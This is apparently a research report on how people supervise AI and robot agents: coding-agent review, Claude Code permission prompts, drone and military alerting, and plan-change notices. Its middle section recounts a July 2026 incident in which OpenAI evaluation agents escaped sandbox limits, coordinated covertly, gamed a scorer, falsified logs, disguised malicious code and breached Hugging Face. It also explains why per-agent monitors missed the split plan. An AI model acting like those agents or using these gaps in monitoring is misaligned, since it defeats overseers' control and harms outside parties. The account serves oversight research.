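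Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, while confidence stayed high throughout. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had not fixed the defect.

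Most had tried to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got:

| How far the checking went | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest loss came between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

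After participants saw how their first-round solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they made better use of their checks. Their confidence was still a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the code. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these percentages are rough because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent users of agents did no better than less frequent users.

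The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so 39% is not an estimate of how many real bugs developers find. The mismatch between confidence and results is more likely to carry over to real work. Long and colleagues cite another study in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning.

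Careful checking also limits how many agents one person can supervise. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time went into the repair itself. Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes on each ticket. The basic formula gives a fan-out of 11 if the developer needs two minutes to read the agent's summary and start the next ticket, but only 3 if she needs ten minutes to check the code properly. A dashboard can help her notice sooner that an agent has finished, but she would still need most of those ten minutes.

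### How often people approve and interrupt

Coding agents can also ask for permission before individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, Claude Code asked before it ran commands or changed files, and that people gradually stopped paying close attention to what they approved, a problem called approval fatigue.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people are more willing to object to the direction of the work than to individual commands, though some of those rejections may be requests for a small change.

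About half of command-line users of Claude Code have written a rule that lets certain commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts.

As people gain experience with a coding agent, they seem to move from approving actions in advance towards letting the agent act unless they interrupt it. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions, and that the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises with experience from about 5% to 9%. The increase in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users watch more closely, because someone who sees no approval prompts can stop an action only by interrupting.

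The blogger ai-agent-economy adds in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. The post summarizes the study loosely, so the exact ratio may not apply to every kind of task. If it is roughly right, a developer running several sessions depends heavily on noticing the agents' questions, which Long and colleagues' participants found difficult.

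Anthropic has since moved most permission decisions from the user to software. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans start in auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

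The difference is large enough to be convincing for prompts of this kind, even though Anthropic has an interest in the result. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report a false-alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocks many harmless commands would slow the agents down.

The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the developer's own environment. Agent A's decision to return dollars instead of cents involves only an ordinary edit to a file the agent has permission to change, so the classifier would be unlikely to stop it.

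## The July 2026 incident with about 1,200 OpenAI agents

In the online shop example, agents A and B went wrong because neither knew what the other was doing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, planned together and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered a week after the attack ended that its agents were the likely attackers.

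Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examines what the agents did and why. Information about what OpenAI's own staff saw, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI.

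### The evaluation and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. From 7 July, its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) without direct internet access. Some could run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking to measure what the models could do.

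Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They all had access to a shared service for downloading software packages, and they found they could leave each other messages there.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data, using weaknesses in the company's software and login credentials they had found online.

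| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet through the package service | An internal OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff trace the scan to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic knocks out the package service | Staff find that agents had administrator rights, and rebuild the service |
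| 7–8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards | OpenAI has just restarted its evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely attackers and stops the evaluation |

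According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. The staff asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI therefore relied partly on Hugging Face's records to find out what its own agents had done.

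### Why the warnings did not stop the agents

OpenAI recorded the agents' actions and their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Many agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI's software for checking chains of thought had mainly covered agents that wrote code for its staff, not research evaluations. The live alerts OpenAI describes came from tools that monitored the infrastructure for network scans, outages and unusual logins. Such an alert can show that an agent is misusing a server without showing why.

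The staff who followed up the 27 June alert found that agents were using the package service as a message board. They advised against stopping the run, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. It says that even on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

In early July, staff responded to the software flaw by taking the service offline, closing the route the agents had used and, according to OpenAI, erasing the old messages. They then restarted the evaluation with its impossible tasks. Agents had reached the internet again by just after midnight on 8 July, and had a new message board that afternoon.

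Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' account seems closer to what happened in June, when staff knew about the message board and let the run continue. An attack on an outside company was also more likely than it may have seemed. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI doesn't make clear whether anyone noticed at the time.

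It is also hard to say who supervised the agents. Researchers launched them, on-call staff handled the alerts, and other people led the incident response. OpenAI has since promised to specify who may pause or shut down an activity, which suggests this was unclear before.

The attack slowed before anyone at OpenAI had linked it to the company's agents. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that some external process ended their runs but doesn't know which, so OpenAI may have been lucky.

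### A shared plan that no supervisor had seen

OpenAI gives some of its agents a collaboration tool for starting a few helpers and exchanging information with them. The agents in ExploitGym had separate tasks and communicated outside this tool.

The main message board began when an agent left a note in the package service asking for ideas. It had spent hours on its task and concluded that the task was impossible. Three hours after the note, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved.

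The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check. METR believes that OpenAI's version did not include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

One agent with a large computing budget became an important coordinator. While it was active, it handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents therefore relied on a shared plan that they constantly revised and that their supervisors had neither seen nor approved.

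The agents also developed rules for changing the plan. An agent could own a shared resource, tell others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, an owner went silent and its file disappeared. Another agent waited, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent for taking over and said it would hold off making changes itself. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. That gave the others little more chance to object than a 30-second window would have given the drone supervisor. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

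The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this joint work. On 11 July, an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part in total, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. METR thinks most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that this was the main aim of about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. These percentages are rough, because METR did not check the classifications closely and says the two aims were often hard to separate. Still, a monitoring check that looked only for stolen answers could have missed much of what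 the agents were doing.

When agents had doubts, they tended to consult the board instead of a person. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first obeyed. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

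A reporting channel might have helped in those few cases, but probably not in most. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. Agents had used improvised message boards since May, and training had rewarded some agents for results they achieved that way. In one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became much more frequent. METR did not investigate the training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

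### What a check of each agent can miss

The agents divided up the attack. One posted working credentials it had found, and others used them. Another only downloaded files from a public page, but those files contained data that other agents had taken from Hugging Face's servers. Monitoring this agent alone would have shown only that it read a public file.

Some agents also did things that made no sense for their own tasks, such as risking breaking their own test programs so that the others could learn what happened. On July 10 and 11, some agents looked for peers that had little computing budget left and would agree to these experiments. A person who saw only the result of one would have recorded a failed run.

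The pattern was much easier to see across the whole group. The share of the board's agents involved in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Counting the agents trying to reach the same outside company might have revealed this without anyone reading a transcript, provided the monitor could recognise traffic routed through other services.

Checking the agents one by one would still have revealed a great deal, because many of them stated in their reasoning that they were cheating or going beyond their task. METR found that agents tried to deceive the automated scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. A group of agents that wrote less about their intentions would be harder to detect from single transcripts.

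### How investigators reconstructed the attack

Working from its own logs, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but couldn't tell which model was behind them. After Hugging Face's more detailed report in late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. A log of actions on Hugging Face's servers can't establish what the agents knew, but METR could read their chains of thought and found strong evidence that they often knew they were doing something unintended.

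METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board, which contained 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took random messages from the board, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and found that most of those agents' transcripts were missing. OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected because they mentioned the board, some of which METR already had. METR estimates that the final set covers a little over 90% of the activity there. Without this test, the investigators might have assumed that the first set was complete.

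Three people could not read that much in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. METR checked samples and found mistakes, including a large amount of data that the software had overlooked. The model's summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For instance, when an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading picture. The figure of 700 attackers is an estimate because it comes from this automated reading.

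In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents also falsified the log to show a different command or result from the real one. Every case METR found was an obvious small test, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to the service that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way.

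OpenAI chose the period that METR could study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how its staff responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment other than the credits, but acknowledges that its wish to keep good relationships with AI companies influenced some editorial decisions.

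METR's findings on how the agents worked together are fairly convincing, because METR could compare the messages with the reasoning of the agents that wrote and read them. METR provides no independent evidence on why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue in June.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it has tightened the network restrictions on its research systems and extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluations of its most advanced models. It wants the monitoring to eventually cover every use in which a model has access to tools.

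The monitors examine an agent's reasoning, individual actions and sequences of actions. Suppose an agent requests a blocked web page, tests whether the package service can fetch it, leaves a note there and returns to look for a reply. Each step could be a mistake or a harmless test, but together they show an agent working around a restriction. A classifier that judges one command at a time could let all four through.

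Monitoring one agent's sequence of actions doesn't reveal a plan whose steps are split among several agents. OpenAI lists unauthorised coordination between agents among the behaviours that should trigger an escalation, but doesn't describe how its monitors would connect the actions of different agents.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. Under its new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to stop all agents of one type or in one evaluation together, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.

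An hour would have been soon enough to matter in July, when the agents took up to 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. But hundreds of agents could set off hundreds of alerts, and staff might need longer to see that the alerts were all about the same attack.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. If false alarms are common, staff may start dismissing alerts too quickly. The new rule also depends on the same kind of human judgement that let the run continue on 27 June.

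## What the supervisor must see when a plan changes

Nobody at OpenAI saw the plan that the agents made together in July 2026, although staff got alerts about the servers the agents misused. Supervisors in the other cases could usually see more, but they could rarely see how the current plan differed from the one they had approved.

### How each case shows a change

| Case | What the person sees | How old it can be | How a plan change appears |
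|---|---|---|---|
| OPS-USERS, good links | Map, timeline and schedule comparison display | Almost current | New task list beside the old one, nothing for swaps between vehicles |
| OPS-USERS, poor links | The same | 40 seconds in the slowest network | The same, but later |
| MARBLE's robots underground | Map with positions, goals and paths, plus object reports | About a second in contact, no fixed limit otherwise | A new goal and path replace the old ones |
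| CADRE | A merged map, but JPL has not described the full display | Not published | Not published |
| Robotaxis | One car's question, at Motional with its proposed plan | Under a second once somebody answers | A question if the car asks, otherwise nothing |
| Coding agents | Logs, summaries and code, or a dashboard such as ParallelPilot's | As long as the developer has been away | Code changes appear as differences, task list changes only if she looks |
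| OpenAI's agents | Alerts about servers and networks | A week from the end of the attack to its discovery | Nothing |

Judging by published descriptions, none of these displays lists the differences between the plan a person approved and the plan the agents are now following. OPS-USERS comes closest, but it compares task lists only before the supervisor approves one.

MARBLE's supervisor saw a robot's new path in place of the old one, so they had to remember the old path to notice the change. That is good enough for route changes, which are frequent and rarely matter. It would be a poor way to show that a team had dropped a task, because the task would simply be missing from the screen.

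A list of differences should also show how the new plan differs from the version the supervisor last saw. Suppose software warns her only when a revision delays the finish by more than 30 seconds compared with the previous version. Thirty revisions that each add 20 seconds would then make the team ten minutes late without a warning. If the software compared each version with the plan she last saw, it would warn her at the second revision. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, recommend this kind of comparison. In their view, an alert's value depends on how much the situation has changed since the user's last update, even if the software's data have barely changed in the past few seconds.

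### What a notice of change should contain

At minute 20 of the farm survey, the supervisor has two minutes to decide whether to leave the drones' new plan alone. She needs five pieces of information:

- **What changed** since the plan she last saw, in terms of plots and drones.
- **What caused it.** The cause may still be there. If she knows only that B went home, she can't tell that A may meet the same headwind on its way to plot 6.
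- **Which goal or limit it affects.** The drones should still photograph all ten plots, but will finish at minute 25 instead of minute 20.
- **What she can still undo, and by when.** C has already photographed plot 7. She can take plot 6 away from A only until minute 22, when contact ends, although A will be working there until minute 25.
- **How old each fact is.** The positions are current, but B's experience of the wind is 13 minutes old.

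The first three items resemble a model for displays developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides what a person should know about an agent into three levels. Level 1 is what the agent is doing and intends to do. Level 2 is why, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these forecasts are.

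The three levels don't include a deadline for stepping in or the age of each fact. A supervisor in constant contact can often manage without this information, but when the link is intermittent, what she can still do depends on both. Chen and colleagues also suggest that someone short of time may need only levels 1 and 3. In the farm survey, omitting level 2 would leave out the headwind, her best reason to doubt the forecast for A.

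### The same change in two notices

This is a bad notice for minute 20:

> PLAN UPDATED (rev. 4). 2 tasks reallocated. B: at base, low battery. A, C: nominal. Coverage: 90%.

The message is accurate, but the supervisor would have to open the plan to find out which tasks moved, and she might take "90%" to mean that the drones had dropped a plot. She also can't tell that she has a decision to make and only two minutes to make it.

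A better notice might look like this, with invented battery forecasts:

> Plot 6 has moved from B to A, and plot 7 from B to C. The survey should end at minute 25 instead of minute 20, with no plots missing. A headwind near plot 6 drained B's battery to the 20% reserve by minute 7, and B is now home. C has already photographed plot 7. A is flying to plot 6 and should land with 27% battery if the wind is no stronger than at minute 7. You can still cancel plot 6 or give it to C, which should land with 24%, but contact ends at minute 22. Positions and battery levels are from minute 20, and the wind reading is from minute 7.

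Most people could read this in about half a minute, and the first two sentences are enough if she has only ten seconds. It also helps with problems the drones don't know about. If the farmer had warned her about people in plot 7, she would see that it was too late to keep C away and could delete the photographs instead of wasting the contact on an order to cancel the flight.

### Do reasons help people judge a plan?

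The best evidence that such details are worth the reading time comes from experiments in which people accept or reject an agent's plan. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues asked people to direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made the first choice wrong.

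Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The second added a text box and a graphic showing the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and how well their sensors would cover the area. The third also showed uncertainty, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the results. The figures in the first row are derived from the differences it reports.

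| Display | Accepted the first choice when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right in 62.5% of the missions. By these rates, participants were right in about 68% when given only the plans, so their judgement added little. They were right in about 80% when also given reasons, and in about 86% when given uncertainty as well. Their workload ratings and decision times did not increase significantly.

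Showing uncertainty helped mainly when the agent was wrong. Correct rejections rose significantly, from 67% to 81%, while the rise in correct acceptances from 87% to 89% was not significant. This may be because a doubt about fog prompts people to check the intelligence reports for something the agent missed.

Later experiments support showing reasons, but they are much less clear about showing anything more. Bhaskara covers five studies in all, including these:

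- Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. People accepted fewer bad suggestions when the display gave a reason, such as dense fog. When it also gave the age of the report about the fog, the improvement disappeared.
- In an earlier study by Wright's group, people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel with the agent's reasons than without them, but more again when the display added a forecast of resource use.
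- Selkowitz and colleagues paused a simulation to ask people about a robot that was travelling with a squad. People understood its reasoning and its likely future best when they saw its reasons and predicted outcomes. With uncertainty added, their scores were no longer significantly better than with simpler displays.

In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) also found that transparency improved performance, but that showing uncertainty might make people like and trust the display less. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report that showing uncertainty did not raise trust further, and that transparency could increase without adding to workload.

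It is probably better for a notice to connect the age of a fact to what depends on it, as the drone notice does when it makes A's battery forecast conditional on the wind at minute 7. Nobody in these studies tested that wording. The convoy result seems to count against including the age of each fact, but people in that study saw only that the report was, for example, an hour old, and had to work out for themselves whether the fog had cleared. Bhaskara notes that this seemed to create ambiguity.

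Most of the studies also tested advice about what to do next, whereas the drone supervisor learns of a change that is already half complete. Bhaskara points out that researchers had yet to find out whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the benefits, which matters a great deal when she has only a two-minute contact.

### When an explanation persuades without informing

An explanation might simply make people more willing to accept whatever the agent proposes. If so, they would accept more good plans and more bad ones, and this would look like a success in a study that measured only trust.

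Mercado and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern, because people who were shown more information got better at telling good plans from bad ones rather than just accepting more of them. When people saw only the plans, they accepted 76% of the right recommendations and 45% of the wrong ones, a gap of 31 percentage points. The gap grew to 54 points when they also saw the reasons, and to 70 when they saw the uncertainty as well.

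In the convoy experiment, people accepted the fewest bad suggestions with the display that gave reasons but not the age of the report, yet trust and usability ratings were lowest with that display. The differences in trust were small, but a designer who chose the display that people trusted most would have picked the wrong one. Chen and colleagues had warned in 2014 that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because someone who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

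Applying these results to the agents of 2026 raises a more serious problem. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information behind them was always accurate. Information from agents built on language models is not guaranteed to be accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, or their reports concealed failures. It is a position paper with no new experiment, but it draws on many studies of how people rely on such systems. In some of these studies, users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

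The 2026 coding studies by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Long and colleagues also suggest that feeling confident or well informed is weak evidence of good judgement. But neither study compared the same notice with and without an explanation, so neither shows that explanations caused the harm.

The best remedy is probably to build notices from facts that the agent did not write. In the online shop example, agent A might report that it had "simplified the price function", which is true and sounds harmless. A separate program could instead run the old and new versions on the same order and search the project for code that uses the result:

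> The price function now returns 50 for an order that used to return 5000. Agent B's invoice page uses this function.

The developer could see that something might be wrong without having to trust A's account. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues mean when they write that people need to be able to see into the loop independently. They also cite evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. For an important choice, the notice should therefore give the facts and the remaining options before the agent's recommendation.

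### Which changes are worth an interruption

A supervisor who got a careful notice of every change would soon stop reading them. Wilkins and colleagues therefore distinguish the value of information, which is how useful a fact is for the supervisor's decisions, from the value of an alert, which is how useful it is to draw her attention to that fact now, given what else she is doing. An important fact may have to wait while she deals with something more urgent. It may also be worth reminding her of something she learned an hour ago if she is about to make a decision that depends on it.

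In principle, one could calculate this. If there is a one in ten chance that a notice leads the drone supervisor to make a change that saves five minutes, the notice is worth half a minute on average, about as long as it takes to read. But Wilkins and colleagues argue that nobody can supply reliable probabilities and values for a real operation, so their software uses rules that the user can adjust. In the version for army units, these were the default settings:

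- It ignores a delay of less than 30 seconds and a position error of less than 150 metres.
- After an alert, it holds back similar alerts about the same unit for 120 seconds, or 90 seconds if they concern the enemy.
- It assumes that the user may have forgotten an alert after 12 minutes.
- It combines related alerts about several small units into one about the larger unit they belong to.

The rules also depend on each user's plan. In a simulated battle, a platoon from A Company had strayed outside its area as enemy vehicles approached. Around 08:05, the battalion's software issued four alerts:

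| Alert | Priority |
|---|---|
| The platoon is near another friendly platoon, with a risk of friendly fire | Flash (the highest) |
| Enemy vehicles at a certain point trigger a planned attack | Immediate |
| Enemy vehicles are 450 metres from the reconnaissance platoon, closer than before | Immediate |
| Eight enemy vehicles are on a route that the plan marked for watching | Routine |

A Company's software issued only the friendly-fire alert. It had access to the same reports, but the planned attack and the marked route were in the battalion's plan, and the battalion commanded the reconnaissance platoon. Both users learned of the danger they could act on, and the company commander avoided three interruptions.

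Over the 90 minutes of detailed simulation, the battalion's software issued 73 alerts, or one every 74 seconds. Experts and the developers judged that fewer than 10% of all alerts were unnecessary and that the software had missed no important situation. That compares well with a children's intensive care unit, cited by Wilkins and colleagues, where 86% of alarms were false. But some of the experts had helped design the system, and the evaluation did not measure whether anyone made better decisions with it. One alert every 74 seconds may also be too many for a commander who has other work to do, even if nearly all are worth reading.

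The rule for holding back repeats also has a weakness, because the software treats anything it has recently shown the user as known to her. MARBLE's supervisor missed a report of a vent even though new reports flashed on the screen. If the software treats a missed alert as read, it will hold back the reminder she needs. A shorter pause between repeats would be safer until she has opened the alert, at least for the most serious alerts.

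Wilkins and colleagues adapted the same software for a small team of robots that search for and follow moving targets. When a robot loses sight of its target, its control program detects this at once, but the user gets an alert only if the robot has not found the target again after a set time. The software also gives a turning robot time to finish before reporting it as stuck. Because of these delays, the robots solve many problems before the user would get an alert.

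One of the most useful alerts for the robots' users came when a robot had sent no status report for five seconds, which usually meant a fault in the robot or the network. The farm survey would need a different rule, because a drone that is silent at minute 12 is behaving normally. If it is still silent at minute 21, when the other two have reported, the system should alert the supervisor immediately, because she has only a minute left to ask the others where it went.

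## When an agent should stop and ask

A clear notice helps the supervisor judge a plan change, but somebody still has to decide whether the agents wait for her answer before acting. If they ask too rarely, she is responsible for changes she would have refused, but asking too often leaves them idle and probably makes her answers worse.

### What silence means under each rule

Designers have four main options, which differ most when nobody answers:

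| Rule | No answer, link up | No answer, link down |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The change waits | The change waits for the next contact at the earliest |
| Veto with a deadline | The change goes ahead at the deadline | The change goes ahead, although nobody could object |
| Threshold on risk or on departure from the plan | Small changes go ahead, and large ones follow a consent or veto rule | The same |
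| Free action within plan limits | The agents never asked, so silence means nothing | The agents keep replanning until they reach a limit |

A threshold might let the drones in the farm survey make any change that delays the finish by less than five minutes. The delay should be measured against the plan the supervisor last approved, not the previous revision.

Under a veto rule, silence can mean that the supervisor agreed, that she was busy, or that the message never reached her. A designer can rule out the last possibility by starting the countdown only when the supervisor's computer confirms that the message is on the screen. The agents then have to wait whenever they lose contact with her, as they would under a consent rule, and the designer still can't tell whether she agreed or was busy.

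### What agents do when the link drops

The agents also need a default for work already under way. In the farm survey, where contact is available for only two minutes in every twenty, drone B flies home at minute 7 whatever the default is, because the battery reserve is a fixed limit.

| Default | Result in the farm survey | Where it fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The drones hover for most of every gap and drain their batteries | A rover that can safely stand still |
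| Return | Nobody finishes a plot, which takes five minutes | Jobs where a lost link usually means trouble |
| Continue the last approved plan | Plots 6 and 7 wait for the supervisor, and the survey ends at minute 26 at best | Independent tasks in stable conditions |
| Replan within limits | The survey ends at minute 25 | Jobs where faults are likely and engineers can write good limits |

Replanning saves only one minute if the supervisor answers at minute 21, but it saves 21 minutes if she misses that contact and answers at minute 41.

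Holding position is safe only if the agent can stay where it is. A robotaxi that holds its position, for example, may block an ambulance. Returning is safer for many robots, but CoSTAR's early rule that robots return as soon as the link dropped kept them from exploring beyond signal range.

The best default is probably for the drones to replan within limits during an expected gap in contact, then finish their current plots and go home if a scheduled contact fails. This default should also cover a supervisor who is connected but doesn't answer, since Waymo's cars kept waiting in the road when too many of them asked for help at once.

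### The veto rule in the four-aircraft experiment

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account of the MIT experiment with four simulated aircraft. In three of the experiment's four versions, an aircraft circled its target indefinitely if the operator gave no order to fire, but in the veto version it fired. An inattentive operator could therefore miss a target in the first three versions and allow an unwanted strike in the veto version.

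In the sessions with 7 events that called for replanning, the four versions performed about equally well. In the sessions with 13, the veto version scored significantly higher than the version that recommended schedule changes, but not significantly higher than the plain table or timeline. The veto version also had the least waiting, partly by design, because its aircraft did not wait for orders to fire.

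Observers rated the veto group best at understanding the current situation but no better than the others at anticipating what would happen next. The rating for understanding depended partly on how long aircraft circled at targets because the operator hadn't noticed them. Since the veto software fired by itself, an operator could earn part of a good rating without noticing anything. The veto group was about as slow to answer commanders' questions as the group with the table, which had the heaviest workload. The researchers suggest that people who no longer gave the orders had to work harder to keep track of events.

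The main drawback was that operators sometimes struck targets that headquarters had removed from the list, even though headquarters announced each removal with a red message and a sound. Operators hit eight such targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. These mistakes were most frequent in the table group, followed by the veto group. The differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight mistakes and three people per version.

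Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the veto group's mistakes may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. They conclude that a veto rule may be unsuitable where a wrong action would do great harm, such as releasing a weapon, but may suit reconnaissance. That seems sensible, although the harm from a wrong strike supports it more than these data do. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan also point to the US Army's Patriot missile system, which soldiers often ran in a similar mode. During the Iraq war it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

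The veto group correctly cancelled 13 strikes but used the veto box for only five of them. For the other eight, people removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Designers should therefore let supervisors withdraw permission as soon as they learn of a problem, without waiting for a countdown.

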